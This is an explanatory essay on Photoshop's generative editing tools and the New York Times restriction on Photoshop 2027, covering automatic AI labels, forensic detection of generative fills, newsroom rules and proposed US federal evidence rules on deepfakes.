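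The email warned that some functions use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", as The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), put it. Using them could add metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated. The email named no feature, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that was altered or wrongly labelled. The Times already had a strict rule against generative AI in news photographs. In the spring, it also reminded freelancers that their writing and visuals must be human work, Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*.

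The Times had helped to develop the kind of record it was now worried about. It co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative and in 2021 built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. PetaPixel reported that the newspaper still supported provenance metadata. This is consistent with the restriction, since a newspaper that wants readers to trust such records has more reason to worry about misleading ones.

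Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the site published its report, and it appears not to have replied publicly by early December, so it is still unclear which functions the Times had in mind. The Verge suggested that even older options, such as automated selection tools, might now count as part of Adobe's AI suite. That seems unlikely to explain the labels, because Adobe attaches them only for generative tools and a selection tool doesn't generate pixels.

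### Using generative AI without choosing it

The Remove tool, which removes whatever the user brushes over, is a better example of the problem, although the Times email did not mention it. Since version 26.0, from October 2024, users have been able to turn generative AI on or off for this tool, or select "Auto" to let Photoshop choose. Adobe discloses that Auto may involve generative AI, and Brinsa explains that Photoshop chooses separately for each area.

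Suppose a photographer leaves the tool on Auto and removes two marks left by a dirty lens. Photoshop might repair one with nearby pixels and the other with a generative model. The photographer made the same movement both times, but the second repair would break a rule against generative AI, even though the photographer never decided to use it. Switching the mode to "generative AI off" prevents this, if the photographer knows about the setting and checks it.

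DIY Photography tested basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 and found that it produced the AI tag, according to Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026). This is weak evidence because an AI model wrote Barlark's article, which doesn't name the retouching tool.

The restriction on version 28 solves only part of the problem. Auto mode is also available in Photoshop 2026, which the Times still allows, and Adobe began attaching automatic labels before Photoshop 2027 came out. A freelancer can therefore follow the instruction and still deliver a photograph with a generative edit and a label. Brinsa defends the restriction because a photographer can check a version number in five seconds without knowing how each tool works. That is a good argument for a temporary measure. A longer-lasting rule would have to list permitted tools and settings, and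 the Times can't easily write that list until Adobe explains which ones are generative.

### Should the labels be automatic?

The main argument for automatic labels is that voluntary ones rely on the people with the most to hide to disclose their edits. Automatic labels also save honest photographers from remembering each edit, and let an editor discover one that the photographer didn't notice. Exempting small edits would be risky, since a fill covering 1% of a frame can remove a weapon from someone's hand. On this view, software should record every generative edit, and people should judge which ones matter.

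Photographers object that people who see the label usually lack the information to judge the edit. A picture desk might receive 1,000 photographs, including 200 in which a generative tool removed dust or a blemish and two in which it removed a person. If every record survives, the desk gets 202 labels, 99% of them for harmless edits. Checking 202 pictures is still much less work than checking 1,000. But a reader who sees only the label has no original to compare with, and may distrust all 202 pictures or learn to ignore the label. The two photographers who removed a person also have the strongest motive to remove the metadata, which they can do by taking a screenshot of the picture.

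The photojournalist Marco Secchi (2026) argues in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* that a picture editor should be able to ask what a photographer changed and get a straight answer. He says this is difficult if the software made a decision that the photographer didn't know about. An automatic record helps because it at least shows that a generative edit took place. It would help more if it included the area and the tool.

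Some photographers don't want generative tools in their editing software. Brian Palmer, a photojournalist for nearly 40 years, writes in *Big Tech Needs to Give Photographers an AI-Free Version of Photoshop* that before the Times restriction he had asked Adobe for versions of Photoshop and Lightroom without them. After the restriction, Foley (2026), in *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe*, raised the idea of a switch. Adobe's legal argument against a switch that turns off the labels doesn't apply to one that turns off the generative tools, because a photograph edited without them needs no AI label.

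## Whether AI edits undermine photographs as evidence

Photographers and editors argue about labels because people use photographs as evidence. A photograph can serve as evidence because light from the scene set the value of each pixel. If it shows a red car at the kerb, something red and car-shaped was very probably there, whereas an artist could have drawn the same car from imagination. Generative Fill breaks this causal link inside the selected area, where a model generates pixels that look plausible in a picture of that kind.

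The part of a photograph outside the selection still records the scene, but the size of a fill is a poor measure of how much evidence is lost. If the question is who attended a meeting, a fill over one face can make the photograph useless, while a new sky over a quarter of the frame may not matter. A viewer who suspects a fill but can't find it has to doubt the whole picture.

### Whether Generative Fill is only faster retouching

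People have altered photographs for nearly as long as they have taken them. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced officials from group portraits with scalpels and airbrushes, and a skilled Photoshop user could do the same long before Adobe released Generative Fill in 2023. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote uses this history to argue against predictions that AI fakes will ruin recordings as a source of knowledge. On this view, people trusted photographs partly because of how cameras work and partly because photographers followed professional norms and editors checked pictures and punished fakers. Those practices can continue even as AI makes editing easier.

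People were never very good at spotting altered photographs by eye either. In a 2017 study by the psychologists Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson, people recognised only about 60% of the photographs that the researchers had altered by conventional means, compared with the 50% they would have got by guessing. Detection was already so close to chance that AI edits can't make it much worse.

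Even if the tool adds nothing to what an expert can do, it may allow many more people to forge photographs. Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, a paper from Adobe, also trace manipulation back to the beginnings of photography, but they conclude that AI has amplified the risk by giving far more people the means. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, note that a convincing edit once required Photoshop expertise and a lot of manual work, but now requires only a text prompt. Suppose a good fake once took a retoucher two hours and now takes five minutes. One person could then make 96 in an eight-hour day instead of four. An editor still needs as long to check each picture, so a checking process that could handle four fakes a day may fail with 96.

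How much AI editing weakens photographs as evidence depends on who is forging them and who is checking them. A government could always afford a retoucher, and a newspaper that knows its photographers doesn't have to inspect every picture a stranger posts. AI editing probably matters most when the forger is an amateur and nobody checks the source, as with a photo of a damaged parcel in a refund claim. Few people would have hired a retoucher to win a £40 refund, so in cases like this the ease of AI editing does seem to make a difference in kind.

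### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described another harm, which they called the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. This could happen even if nobody ever used Generative Fill to deceive. Palmer similarly worries that AI images "sow doubt" about every real photograph, including those by photojournalists.

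In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd. Such corroboration is the usual answer to the liar's dividend, and it works well for public events.

Witnesses are less helpful when the alleged fake is one object in a real scene. A politician photographed with an envelope of cash can admit that the meeting took place but claim that someone added the envelope to the picture. The other guests may not have noticed whether it was there. Content Credentials could even support a false denial if the photographer had used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust, because the file would then carry a record of AI editing.

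It is unclear how much liars gain by calling real evidence fake. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians won back some support by calling a true scandal misinformation when people had only read about it, but generally not when people had seen it on video. The experiments did not cover still photographs, for which the effect may fall somewhere in between.

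### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

In March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children, and the major news agencies distributed it. Within hours the Associated Press, Reuters, AFP and others withdrew it because details such as the edge of Princess Charlotte's sleeve did not fit together. The princess apologised the next day and said she sometimes experimented with editing. The file's metadata showed that it had been saved in Photoshop, but there is no public evidence that anyone used Generative Fill. Ordinary cutting and pasting could have caused the faults.

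This was conventional manipulation, and the usual checks caught it, though a little late. But doubt spread beyond that picture. AFP's news director said the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. When the princess announced in a video later that month that she had cancer, some people online claimed the video was AI-generated.

### How well software finds a Photoshop fill

Researchers have built two kinds of software that might settle arguments over whether a photo is authentic. Forgery localization marks the pixels that someone altered. Synthetic image detection gives the whole image one score for the likelihood that a model generated it.

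Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *TGIF*, tested both kinds on 74,976 forged images, which they made from 3,124 photographs. In each photograph they replaced one object with a generated object of the same type, such as a real cat with a generated cat. They used two open models, Stable Diffusion 2 and its successor SDXL, as well as Firefly in Photoshop 25.4.0. (Firefly refused to make knives and, for some reason, frisbees, so they left both out.)

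They scored localization with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Precision* is the share of marked pixels that are forged, and *recall* is the share of forged pixels that the software marks. Suppose a fill covers 240,000 pixels and the software marks 300,000, of which 210,000 lie inside the fill. Precision is 0.7, recall is 0.875 and F1 is about 0.78. A person looking at the result could tell roughly where the fill was.

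Three of the eight localization methods did about this well on Photoshop's fills, but they did worse after the researchers compressed the images. The table shows their F1 scores. JPEG and WebP are common web image formats, and a lower quality number means heavier compression.

| Method | Uncompressed | JPEG, quality 80 | JPEG, quality 60 | WebP, quality 80 | WebP, quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
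| CAT-Net | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TruFor | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| MMFusion | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The detection methods work on uncompressed files because a camera leaves faint noise across the whole picture and earlier compression leaves its own traces. A fill has neither, so the software looks for a patch where these patterns stop. Compressing the file again discards much of this detail, and CAT-Net, which relies on compression traces, goes from the best of the three methods to useless.

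This is a problem for anyone checking a picture from social media. It may also be a problem for a picture desk, since a photographer who exports an edited picture as a JPEG compresses it after making the fill. An editor with doubts would do better to ask for the camera's original file and compare it with the submitted picture.

The F1 scores are averages over forged images only, so they don't measure how often the software marks part of an untouched photograph, which is the error rate that matters most to a photographer accused of faking a picture.

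Detectors identify AI fills much better when they are trained on similar fills. Epstein and colleagues trained a simple detector on Firefly's own fills, and it reached an F1 of 0.96 on new ones. When they trained it only on pieces of fully generated Firefly images pasted into real images, it reached 0.44. Adding Stable Diffusion fills to that training raised the score to 0.89, which suggests that different models leave partly similar traces. The fills in the study came from the first Firefly model and covered 15 to 35% of each picture, much more than ordinary retouching does.

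### Pasted fills and regenerated images

Inpainting software can either paste only the filled area back into the original photograph or keep the model's whole image, which has new pixels even outside the area the user selected. The two results may look the same to a viewer. Mareen and colleagues found that Photoshop pastes the fill back with a soft border a few pixels wide, as the blending rule suggests.

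Tools that locate AI edits depend on differences between the real and generated parts of a photo, but many current models remove those differences. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) explain in *DiffusionPrint* that these models compress the picture into a smaller set of numbers, edit those, and then rebuild every pixel from them. Even where the scene looks unchanged, the rebuilt pixels lose the camera's noise and much of their finest detail, so their statistics resemble those of the generated areas.

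In *TGIF2*, Mareen and colleagues expanded their collection to 271,788 forged images, adding edits by three FLUX.1 models from Black Forest Labs. They also added fills at random places to test whether the detection methods were finding forgeries or just objects. On Photoshop's fills, which they had not updated, the three best methods scored between 0.72 and 0.86. On regenerated images, none of the eight methods averaged above 0.14. The regenerated images all came from Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, because the Photoshop images were all pasted.

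Retraining MMFusion on regenerated images raised its average score from 0.13 to 0.74, but methods retrained on one family of models did much worse on images from the others. Retraining could also lead a method to mark objects instead of edits. After training only on replaced objects, TruFor marked a tennis racket in a picture where the generative model had changed a patch of background. *DiffusionPrint* further improves localization on regenerated images, but it was not tested on images from Adobe either.

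These results mean that a Generative Fill edit is easier to detect than an edit by software that returns a whole new image. Photoshop's newer Prompt to Edit feature works without a selection, so its edits may well be harder to detect too. Enlarging an image can also hide a fill. Mareen and colleagues enlarged pasted forgeries with an open AI tool, Real-ESRGAN, then shrank them back to their original size. TruFor's average score fell from 0.78 to about 0.2, and CAT-Net's from 0.87 to below 0.1. If Photoshop's Generative Upscale has a similar effect, a photographer who uses it only to sharpen a blurry fill could accidentally destroy the evidence of the fill.

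Whole-image detectors are unreliable at identifying Firefly edits. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 337,272 inpainted images and 30,620 real ones. It reported AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random edited image a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detectors scored 0.43 to 0.46 on Firefly edits. JPEG compression made little difference to their overall results, partly because the researchers had trained them on compressed images.

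The detectors probably scored low on Firefly more because its edits were small than because of Firefly itself. Its edits covered 5.5% of the picture on average, and all three detectors were near chance on any edit below 5%. They scored much higher on several older models, whose edits covered 56% on average. Pandolfini and colleagues also class Firefly among the models that regenerate the image, which conflicts with what Mareen and colleagues observed in Photoshop. Either way, a low "AI score" from such a detector is almost no evidence that a photograph is free of small fills.

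### What newsrooms and contests allow

News organisations mostly rely on rules about what photographers may do. The Associated Press lets its photographers tone a picture and clean up sensor dust, but in August 2023 it prohibited using generative AI to add or remove any elements. The New York Times does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, according to a 2025 explanation quoted in *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*. Brinsa adds that Times contributors may adjust colour only minimally, and only to show the event as it happened.

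World Press Photo, which runs one of the best-known photojournalism contests, had planned to accept AI-generated images in its experimental Open Format category. It dropped the plan in November 2023 after photographers objected, and excluded both generated images and generative fill.

Palmer bases his case for a "Photoshop Neutral" on darkroom practice. When people point out that he already uses digital tools, he agrees, but he limits himself to edits photojournalists could ethically make with film, such as adjusting exposure and contrast, cropping lightly or correcting a colour cast. He doesn't erase people or make an explosion look bigger. He also sees Photoshop Neutral as a teaching tool for schools, and he worries about how long photographers can avoid the generative tools in ordinary Photoshop.

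The darkroom standard answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't quite justify a ban on tools. Darkroom workers painted out dust spots on prints, and nobody thought this dishonest. They could also fake a picture with scissors and glue. The standard is whether an edit changes what the picture shows. A ban on generative tools is stricter in some cases, but it is easier to check and spares editors from arguing about every small edit. It would not stop anyone who wants to deceive, because ordinary Photoshop would still be available.

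### How a photograph gets into court

In US federal courts, the side that offers a photograph must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the photograph is what that side claims. Usually a witness who saw the scene testifies that the photograph shows it fairly and accurately. If nobody saw the scene, as when a security camera records an empty shop, someone can instead describe how the system works and who kept the recordings. Neither method requires a forensic test or a signed edit record.

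The standard is low because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the photograph authentic. The jury then decides whether it is. For many other questions about admitting evidence, the judge must find that the necessary fact is more likely true than not, a stricter test called preponderance of the evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains both standards in its May report on proposed rule changes.

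The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which would apply the stricter test to some disputed items. Under the draft in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), a party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce evidence that could support that finding. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

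Suppose a tenant sues over a fall and offers a photograph of a cracked stair, and the landlord claims that the tenant added the crack with Generative Fill. Today, the tenant's testimony that the stair looked like that would normally be enough to put the photograph before the jury. Under the draft, the landlord's accusation alone would not change this, which is a sensible defence against the liar's dividend. If the landlord produced an earlier copy of the same photograph without the crack, the tenant would have to convince the judge that the photograph is authentic. A record of AI use in the file would be weaker support for the landlord, because the AI may have edited something other than the crack.

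The landlord might also offer a heat map from a forgery detector. A separate proposal, Rule 707, could then apply, because it covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Under the committee's latest version, the side offering such output would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the system is reliable. This requirement seems reasonable, given how compression affected the scores above.

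### The stalled rules on AI evidence

Neither proposal is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 but declined to advance it in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee has never published Rule 901(c) for comment. In May 2025 it chose to keep the draft ready in case problems appeared, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

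Critics of the delay worry that fake images will sway juries. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Maura Grossman argued that fake images can have profound effects on perception and memory, so judges need a way to keep images from jurors when there is credible evidence they are fake. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries should decide whether evidence is authentic. This would protect jurors from persuasive fakes, but it would also take a question of fact away from them in every case, including the great majority where nothing was faked.

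The main argument for waiting is that few cases have come up. According to testimony in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), the committee's reporter, the scholar who drafts its rules, had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence as of November 2025. OpenAI and Meta have since warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also found few cases so far.

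A Texas case suggests that published decisions are a poor way to count fake evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The court never ruled on whether the material was authentic, so a search for rulings on fake evidence would have missed the case. The rule-makers learned of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, let alone Generative Fill.
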